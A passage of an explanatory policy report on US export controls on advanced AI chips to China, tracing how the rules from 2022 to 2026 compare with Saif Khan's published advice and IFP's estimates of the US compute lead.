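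In October 2023 BIS dropped the link test. According to CSET, a data-centre chip now needed a full licence if its score was at least 4,800, or if its score was at least 1,600 and its performance density (the score divided by the chip's area in square millimetres) was at least 5.92. Without the density test, a firm could have sold a larger number of smaller chips instead. The table applies the tests to the A100, which measures 826 square millimetres, to the A800, and to an imaginary chip made by cutting an A100 into three.

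| Chip | Score | Link speed | Density | October 2022 rule | October 2023 rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | 600 GB/s | 6.04 | Licence | Licence |
| A800 | 4,992 | 400 GB/s | 6.04 | No licence | Licence |
| One third of an A100 | 1,664 | any | 6.04 | No licence | Licence |

A quarter of an A100 would score 1,248 and not be controlled, but four of them on one circuit board would be, because BIS adds up the scores of the chips on a board. BIS chose density as a sign of modern technology. A low score limit alone would have covered old data-centre chips and ordinary gaming chips, which BIS did not want to control.

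The update also extended the licence requirement to 43 more countries and to the foreign subsidiaries of Chinese companies. A Chinese firm now needed a licence to buy the chips for a data centre in Saudi Arabia, for example, but it could still rent them from a cloud company. CSET expected such rentals to be one of the next questions for BIS.

Officials had argued for months about where to set the new limit. One person told The Wire China that the Commerce Department proposed letting Nvidia sell a chip roughly equal to the A800, and that the White House and the other three agencies refused. Khan was on Raimondo's staff by that December, but no account gives Khan's position in the dispute.

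### How closely the rules matched Khan's advice

Khan's papers from 2019 to early 2021 are a good guide to the equipment rules and a poor guide to the chip rules.

| Subject | Khan's published advice | Government policy |
|---|---|---|
| Chipmaking equipment | Refuse it to Chinese fabs; possible thresholds included 45, 28 and 16 nm | Presumed refusal for Chinese fabs making logic chips at 16/14 nm or below |
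| Finished AI chips | Refuse the Chinese state, its military suppliers and human-rights violators; sell to other civilians | Presumed refusal for all buyers in China |
| Allies | Impose controls together | The United States went first; Japan and the Netherlands followed |
| Chips made abroad | Use American powers over them only in serious cases | Applied those powers to all advanced AI chips bound for China |
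| Cloud computing | Check the identity of large customers | Commerce was preparing such a rule in late 2023 |

The equipment threshold is the closest match, since the government chose the narrowest of these three options. That doesn't prove officials took the number from Khan, because most manufacturers also changed to three-dimensional transistors at the 16/14 nm generation, which makes it a natural threshold for anyone to choose.

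On finished chips, the policy dropped Khan's distinction between dangerous buyers and ordinary ones. According to CSIS, the Obama administration tried to apply such a distinction in 2015 by stopping Intel from selling its Xeon processors to Chinese military supercomputing centres, but China's National University of Defense Technology kept building supercomputers with the latest Xeons, which it obtained through shell companies. If the government can't tell which buyers work for the military, it must allow sales to everyone or to no one. Khan had proposed reporting by chip sellers to avoid this choice, but the reports would have come from the same buyers and middlemen who had evaded the Intel ban.

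Officials were also more worried about the pace of AI than Khan had been in his papers. According to Carnegie, NSC staff assumed that AI capabilities would rise steeply with computing power, and that small early restrictions would therefore have large effects later. The H100 was about to enter full production, and they wanted to act before Chinese companies could buy it. Jake Sullivan, the national security adviser, said in September 2022 that staying a couple of generations ahead was no longer enough, and that the United States must keep "as large of a lead as possible".

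Khan's cost estimates supported that change of aim, even if the policy advice had not. They implied that a government could easily afford the extra cost of using chips a generation or two behind. Citing Khan's 2020 paper, Carnegie similarly explains the new aim by saying that China could combine many older chips if it ignored the cost and the electricity use. By 2022 officials were planning for a China willing to bear the expense that the paper had stressed.

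Khan and Flynn had also warned against restricting chips before equipment. CSIS reports that in September 2022, when only the ban on Nvidia's and AMD's best chips was public, critics similarly warned that the lost sales would go to Chinese designers. The October rules addressed this by restricting chips, fabs and machine parts at the same time, so that Chinese designers who gained customers would struggle to get their chips made. This was a reasonable solution to the problem Khan and Flynn had raised, though they had recommended a different one.

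In 2021, Khan warned that broad chip controls could do irreparable harm to the American industry. That has not happened so far to Nvidia, the company with the most at stake. Its sales in China almost tripled between 2022 and 2024, though China's share of its revenue fell from 21% to 13% because its sales elsewhere grew faster. This is a weak test of the warning, since Nvidia kept selling less powerful versions of its chips to China and the AI boom brought in customers Khan could not have counted on in 2021.

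### The agreement with Japan and the Netherlands

In October 2022 the United States imposed the chip controls without the allied support that Khan had made a condition. Dutch and Japanese officials had been reluctant during months of talks to restrict companies such as ASML and Tokyo Electron. Alan Estevez, who led BIS, called the move "a down payment" that showed the Americans had something at stake too. Khan had made a similar argument in 2021.

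US efforts to win Dutch and Japanese support for the controls seem to have worked, at least in part. Sullivan met Dutch and Japanese officials separately in January 2023, and by the end of the month both countries had agreed to follow the US controls. According to CSIS, the Netherlands agreed in March to restrict exports of the most advanced immersion scanners, which can make chips at 14 nm and below. Kazuto Suzuki of the University of Tokyo told The Wire China that Japan accepted the lost profits because it could not accept a conflict with the United States.

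The three governments never fully agreed on which tools and companies to cover, or on whether their engineers could keep servicing machines already in China. American rules were stricter on each point. The largest American toolmakers, Applied Materials, KLA and Lam Research, complained that this put them at a disadvantage to foreign rivals. Khan had predicted that complaint in 2021. The allies' agreement reduced the disadvantage but did not remove it.

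### Testimony and the diffusion rule

Khan testified for the Commerce Department before the House Energy and Commerce Committee on 13 December 2023. *Statement of Saif Khan* (Khan, 2023) sets out the department's programme, so it is weak evidence of Khan's private views, but it shows that the job extended well beyond chips. Khan described the new AI Safety Institute, which Vice President Harris and Raimondo had announced the month before. The institute would write guidelines for testing AI models and provide places to test them, particularly the most advanced ones. BIS would also regularly survey American developers about how they built such models and kept them secure.

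Khan told the committee that the October 2023 update to the chip controls aimed to limit the development of next-generation models as well as military AI. This purpose was broader than the one in Khan's CSET papers, which had mostly concerned particular buyers and uses.

Khan also reported that the department was drafting a rule requiring cloud companies to verify foreign customers and notify the government about some of their work. Khan said the rule would give officials a better view of foreign AI development on American cloud services. It would not by itself stop a Chinese company from renting chips it could no longer buy.

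The administration's last large step was the AI diffusion rule of January 2025, which sorted the world's countries into three tiers for access to advanced AI chips. Supporters wanted to stop chips from reaching China through third countries. ITIF, a Washington think tank critical of the controls, objected in *Export Controls Should Advance US Semiconductor Leadership* (2025) that the rule would have imposed complex restrictions on all but 18 close allies. Michael Horowitz, a Defense Department official who worked on the rule, acknowledged that tighter restrictions may leave more room for Chinese suppliers.

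The diffusion rule was due to take effect on 15 May 2025, according to ITIF's *Export Controls Chip Away US AI Leadership* (2025), but the Trump administration withdrew it that month. Khan's Commerce post covered AI policy, but none of these accounts connects Khan with drafting the rule.

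## What has Khan argued about selling AI chips to China since leaving government?

Khan now argues that the United States should keep its advanced AI chips out of China, because Chinese firms cannot make enough of their own and every imported chip adds to their supply. Khan and colleagues made this case in two papers for the Institute for Progress (IFP) in late 2025, while the Trump administration was weighing the sale of a particular Nvidia chip. In July 2026, IFP listed Khan as a Distinguished Technology Fellow, and the second paper, from December 2025, was the newest work on Khan's page. The page also lists an October 2025 plan for securing America's supply of rare earths. Khan had warned in 2021 that China might withhold them.

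The administration had already reversed itself over the H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia designed to fit under the export thresholds. In April 2025 officials told Nvidia that it needed a licence to sell the H20 to China, because they feared Chinese supercomputers would use it. In July they lifted the restriction as part of a trade agreement with Beijing, according to Export Compliance Daily's *Lawmakers Former Officials Call on Trump to Reverse Decision to Allow H20* (2025). They later added a 15% export fee, according to ChinaTalk's *EMERGENCY POD*. Twenty security and policy specialists protested in a letter published by Americans for Responsible Innovation (2025). The signatories included Tim Fist of IFP, who co-wrote the December paper with Khan, but not Khan himself. In August, President Trump said he might let China have a version of Blackwell, Nvidia's newest generation of chips, with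 its performance cut by 30% to 50%.

### The B30A: half the chip at half the price

The likely candidate was the B30A chip. Nvidia's flagship, the B300, has two processor dies (the pieces of silicon that do the calculating) and eight stacks of fast memory. Press reports gave the B30A one die, four stacks and a price of about $22,500, compared with $53,000 for the B300. Khan and colleagues argued in *Should the US Sell Blackwell Chips to China?* (Institute for Progress, 2025) that halving a chip restricts very little, because a buyer can make up the lost performance by linking twice as many.

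Khan and colleagues estimated that to match a cluster of B300s, a buyer of B30As would spend 1.1 times as much on servers, twice as much on networking and 0.8 times as much on energy. The total would be 1.24 times as high, weighting each item by its share of a typical cluster's cost (71%, 19% and 10%). They thought Beijing could easily cover the difference with subsidies. The B30A would score about 30,000 on BIS's performance measure, more than 12 times the H20's score and 18 times the limit for chips of its density.

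To estimate how sales would affect the American lead, Khan and colleagues multiplied the number of chips each side would get by the performance of each chip. They expressed the result in B300-equivalents, each equal to the compute of one B300 chip. They estimated Nvidia's 2025 output from its revenue and average prices, and assumed that its installed stock would grow 2.3-fold in 2026. Since Nvidia used 63% of TSMC's capacity for packaging AI chips, they divided by 0.63 to include the other American designers. The totals were 3.67 million B300-equivalents for 2025 and 6.89 million for 2026.

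Huawei's output was far smaller. Five estimates for 2025 ranged from 40,000 to 146,000 B300-equivalents, and two forecasts for 2026 were 62,000 and 160,000. Khan and colleagues averaged the two forecasts and added 50% for other Chinese designers, which gave 167,000. They assumed that American buyers get 75% of the chips that do not go to China. With no exports to China and no smuggling, American buyers would get 5.17 million B300-equivalents, 31 times the 167,000 from Chinese designers.

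| Scenario for 2026 | B300-equivalents reaching China | US lead if chipmakers can expand output | US lead if they cannot |
|---|---|---|---|
| No exports, no smuggling | 0 | 31 times | 31 times |
| No exports, 4% of US output smuggled | 276,000 | 11.7 times | 11.2 times |
| China buys 26% of Nvidia's planned output | 1.13 million | 4.0 times | 3.3 times |
| China buys 45% of Nvidia's planned output | 1.95 million | 2.4 times | 1.7 times |
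| China buys 45% of all planned US output | 3.10 million | 1.6 times | China leads by 1.1 times |

The arithmetic is correct, so the result depends on how much China would buy. The 26% is China's share of Nvidia's revenue before the 2022 controls. The 45% comes from an analogy with chipmaking equipment, which Chinese fabs stockpiled in 2024. Both scenarios assume large purchases. At $22,500 each, the B30As would cost about $51 billion in the 26% scenario and about $88 billion in the 45% scenario. The July letter cites H20 orders worth $16 billion from Tencent, ByteDance and Alibaba together. Chinese firms would presumably have wanted the B30A far more than the H20, but the last row of the table is an extreme case, as Khan and colleagues acknowledged.

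The 31-fold lead compares only chips made in a single year. Khan and colleagues put the American lead in installed AI supercomputers at about fivefold. The 31-fold figure also assumes that smuggling stops completely. With smuggling at the rate they estimated for 2024, the lead is less than 12-fold even without any legal sales.

Khan and a co-author, Georgia Adamson, discussed the paper with Gregory Allen on the CSIS podcast *What Sales of Nvidia's Blackwell Chip to China Would Mean*. They covered the B30A's performance and the likely effects of exporting it.

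### The H200: an older chip that is still useful

In November 2025 Trump decided against selling Blackwell chips to China, and officials then considered selling the H200, the best chip of Nvidia's previous generation, Hopper. Khan, Burga and colleagues (2025) published *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China?* on 7 December. Their case was harder to make this time because the H200 gives buyers less for their money than the B300.

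The gap in performance per dollar between the H200, a Hopper chip, and the B300, a Blackwell chip, depends on the length of the numbers used in the calculations. Blackwell chips can calculate with 4-bit numbers, while Hopper chips need at least 8 bits. With 8-bit numbers, the H200 offers 70% of the B300's training performance per dollar, and a Chinese company would pay about 50% more for an equally powerful training cluster. If the B300 can use 4-bit numbers, the H200 offers only 20% of its training performance per dollar. Khan and colleagues relied mainly on the 8-bit comparison because industry experts told them that no company was yet getting the full benefit of 4-bit arithmetic in training.

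Nvidia advertised a much larger gap of 30 times for running trained models. Khan and colleagues broke this figure into parts:

- a factor of 2 from giving only the Blackwell chips 4-bit arithmetic
- a factor of 3.5 from choosing a task that suits Blackwell's larger groups of tightly linked chips
- a factor of 2.5 from ignoring Blackwell's higher price

Together these factors account for about an 18-fold difference, which reduces the 30-fold advantage to 1.7-fold. The networking factor is the most doubtful, since Nvidia no longer sells Hoppers in such large groups and a Chinese buyer would have to configure them without Nvidia's help. Khan and colleagues reported that without this networking, large models at normal commercial speeds would cost 2.5 to 5 times as much to run on H200s.

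Other evidence in the paper is that Hoppers made up most of the chips in 18 of the 20 most powerful publicly documented clusters in December 2025, and that Huawei did not plan to match the H200 until the end of 2027 at the earliest.

The export scenarios use the October method, but with weaker Chinese demand because the H200 is worse value. Without exports or smuggling, the United States would have 21 times as much compute made in 2026 as China, measured by 8-bit speeds, or 49 times as much if American companies made full use of 4-bit arithmetic. Unlimited H200 sales would reduce the 21-fold lead to between 1.3 and 4.0 times, and the 49-fold lead to between 2.1 and 6.7 times.

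### What the January 2026 rule would allow

The day after the paper came out, Trump announced that Nvidia could sell H200s to approved Chinese customers in return for a 25% surcharge, as Albergotti (2025) reported in *Trump says Nvidia can sell powerful H200 AI chips to China*. IAPS's *New BIS Licensing Policy for H200s* describes the limits in the rule that BIS issued on 13 January 2026. BIS would judge applications case by case for chips with a score below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second. Exports of each model could not exceed half the number ever sold for use in the United States. Sellers also had to certify that American customers would face no delays, and Chinese buyers had to screen their own users.

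The Washington think tank CNAS (2026) estimated that the 50% limit would let China buy 850,000 H200s if Nvidia had sold two million, 85% of them to American customers. Including the MI325X, a comparable AMD chip, brought the total to the equivalent of nearly 900,000 H200s.

The B300 scores 60,000 on the BIS measure and the H200 about 15,800, so one B300 equals about 3.8 H200s. In Khan's unit, the full quota of 900,000 H200s therefore equals about 237,000 B300s. That is 1.4 times the 167,000 that Khan and colleagues expected all Chinese designers to produce in 2026, and 3.4% of expected American output. Excluding smuggling, the full quota would cut the American lead from 31 times to about 13 times by the October paper's method. That is a large loss, but still well short of the near-parity in the unlimited scenarios.

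The BIS score overrates the B300 because it counts 4-bit arithmetic in full. At 8-bit precision, one B300 equals about 2.5 H200s, and the quota would cut the lead from 21 times to between 8 and 9 times. The comparison with Chinese output does not change, because Huawei's chips also don't support arithmetic below 8 bits.

IAPS said the quota equaled about two years of Chinese production, citing IFP's range of 60,000 to 160,000 B300-equivalents a year. In the October paper, that range covers only Huawei. If the other Chinese designers are included, the quota is closer to a year and a half of production.

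The estimate of Chinese output is the least certain figure in these comparisons. Khan and colleagues noted that every Huawei AI chip known to have been taken apart contained processor dies from TSMC and memory from South Korea, which Huawei had stockpiled. They estimated that Chinese-made memory could support only 55,000 B300-equivalents in 2026. If the stockpiles ran out, the quota would equal more than four years of domestic production.

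Their smuggling estimate is also shaky. It starts from 140,000 chips smuggled in 2024 and assumes that smuggling grows at the same rate as American production. That gives 276,000 B300-equivalents in 2026, more than the legal quota. This would be equivalent to about a million H100s, seven times as many as in 2024.

### The case for selling, and Khan's replies

David Sacks, the White House's AI adviser, backed H200 sales as a way to bring American competition into Huawei's home market, according to Bloomberg Government's *China Is ‘Rejecting’ H200, Outfoxing US Strategy, Sacks Says* (2025). The argument is that if Chinese companies build on Nvidia's chips and software, Huawei loses the customers and revenue it needs to improve, and American technology remains the world standard. ITIF adds that sales in China help pay for American research. An Nvidia spokesman quoted in Semafor's *With chip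 exports the US China AI race will go global* said the United States gains when approved businesses "can buy American". Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, said China would still not get Blackwell chips and called the H200 "suboptimal", according to The Star's *Trump administration faces backlash over Nvidia H200 AI chip sales to China* (2026).

Khan and colleagues answered that equipment controls limit how many chips Huawei can make, and that it can sell all of them whether or not Nvidia is in the market. An American chip sold to China therefore adds to the country's supply without replacing a Chinese one. Khan and colleagues also expected the Chinese government to reserve part of the market for Huawei through purchasing mandates and import restrictions, whatever the US did.

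The dependence argument is harder to dismiss when it comes to software. Huawei's software is unreliable, and a ban on American chips could push China's best AI companies to fix it. Khan and colleagues conceded that this was plausible but replied that it was happening anyway, since Beijing had already made the AI company DeepSeek train on Huawei chips, and DeepSeek had failed to complete the run. Better software would also help Huawei little while it lacked chips to run it on.

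Their point about supply also applies to research funding. If Nvidia can sell everything TSMC makes for it, a sale to China mostly replaces a sale to someone else and brings in little extra money. This holds only while chips are scarce. IFP's later study, *When Do More AI Chips for China Mean Fewer* (2026), examines whether making H200s for China would divert chips from American customers.

Khan's replies are strongest for the next few years, because they depend on Huawei remaining unable to expand production. But Khan and his colleagues cited a forecast that SMIC's production of Huawei's AI dies would grow 2.75-fold during 2026. Their conclusion depended on stricter equipment controls, above all a ban on the immersion scanners that China could still buy. Without such a ban, the case for selling Nvidia's chips to China to hold back Huawei would strengthen as Huawei's output rose.

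Other critics doubt that the lead in compute justifies strict controls. Brookings' *If superintelligence isn’t imminent, the Trump administration may be right to loosen* (February 2026) argues that such controls make sense mainly if AI far beyond human ability is close. Otherwise they may fail while shutting American firms out of the world's largest chip market. The article relied on the view that AI progress had plateaued, which rapid advances since then have contradicted. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) contends that controls alone will largely fail to slow Chinese AI, and not only because of smuggling. Khan and colleagues accepted part of this, listing China's advantages in electricity, trained scientists and efficient engineering, but concluded that these made chips the one American advantage worth protecting.

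### Dependence in 2020 and in 2025

Sacks's argument sounds much like Khan and Flynn's 2020 case for keeping China dependent on imported chips. Khan's 2021 advice still allowed most civilian sales, but the IFP papers oppose selling China any advanced chips, and neither explains the change.

Khan has always relied on equipment controls, not chip sales, to hold back China's own chip industry. The 2020 plan put those controls first, and by 2025 Khan thought they had left Chinese fabs unable to replace the American chips. The earlier and later positions can therefore be read as steps in one plan.

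This explains only part of the change. In 2021 Khan had wanted to protect the revenue from civilian sales, but that revenue mattered less once AI companies elsewhere were competing for every chip. Khan and Flynn had hoped for influence over Beijing, but IAPS points out that a buyer that already has hundreds of thousands of chips has less to fear from losing the next shipment. Khan's aim had also shifted from keeping chips away from particular users to limiting China's total compute, and who buys the chips makes no difference to that total.

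The January rule is closer to Khan's 2021 advice than his later papers are, because it allows sales to civilian companies that agree to checks. Jon Finer, a deputy national security adviser under Biden, objected that the rule would rely on Chinese buyers to police themselves, according to BusinessWorld's *Trump's greenlight for Nvidia AI chips to China draws fire from lawmakers*. The same objection applies to Khan's 2021 proposal.

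### Approvals without deliveries

Days after Trump's announcement, Sacks said of the Chinese, "They're rejecting our chips." Wang and Delach's *Acceleration or Autonomy?* describes how Chinese commentators disagreed over whether to buy H200s to develop AI faster or refuse them to promote self-reliance. By January the Chinese government had decided to block imports, according to CSIS's *The Future of Nvidia’s H200 in China*.

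Khan and colleagues had not foreseen Beijing's refusal. In October they wrote that its restrictions on weaker Nvidia chips would probably be short-lived, and in December that Chinese companies would want large numbers of H200s. They seem to have been right about the companies' demand but wrong, at least at first, about how the government would respond. Still, the refusal hurt Sacks's plan more than Khan's argument, because the plan depended on China buying the chips. It also fits Khan's prediction that Beijing would protect Huawei's market.

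The size of the demand became public on 19 November 2026, when Brian Mast, the Republican chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, released normally confidential licensing records. Companies had asked to sell China 3.4 million AI chips, and BIS had approved more than 879,000, according to the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026). The approvals, made between December 2025 and May 2026, included 75,000 chips for Alibaba and 150,000 for Tencent, Deccan Chronicle reported in *US Approved Nearly 900,000 AI Chips Sales To China In Six Months* (2026). Both companies are on the Pentagon's list of alleged Chinese military companies, so these sales might have failed even Khan's 2021 test for military ties.

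However, the records, dated 11 May, are marked "Approved, not shipped", and Nvidia reportedly said it had stopped sending H200s to China, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026). The 237,000 B300-equivalents are therefore the amount the rule permitted, and Chinese companies may have received very little of it.

Chinese companies had other ways to get American compute. On 31 May 2026 BIS confirmed that sellers need a licence to supply advanced chips to Chinese companies' overseas subsidiaries, a requirement it had introduced in 2023. Officials disagreed about whether there had been a gap in the rule, according to Tech Times' *BIS Closed China AI Chip Loophole* (2026). The requirement still did not cover rented chips.

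The Commerce Department addressed rentals with a new rule on 16 November. The rule restricts exports to data centres that provide "significant volumes" of computing to companies from countries under American arms embargoes, including China, according to *US Tightens Advanced AI Chip Export Restrictions On China* (2026). The announcement came during renewed scrutiny of Megaspeed, a Singapore data-centre company and large buyer of Nvidia chips. American authorities have been investigating Megaspeed since 2024, and Tang's *AI chip export restrictions target China's access to U.S. technology* (2026) describes the company as suspected of diverting chips to China.

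For rentals, Khan had earlier proposed checking the identity of large cloud customers. The new rule instead targets data-centre owners, who risk losing their supply of chips if they serve too many Chinese customers. It also covers renting by Chinese companies, which Khan's 2025 estimates leave out. Those estimates assign each chip to the country of the company that buys it, so a B300 in Singapore counts toward America's partners even if a Chinese company rents it all year. The more chips Chinese companies rent this way, the more the estimates overstate the American lead.
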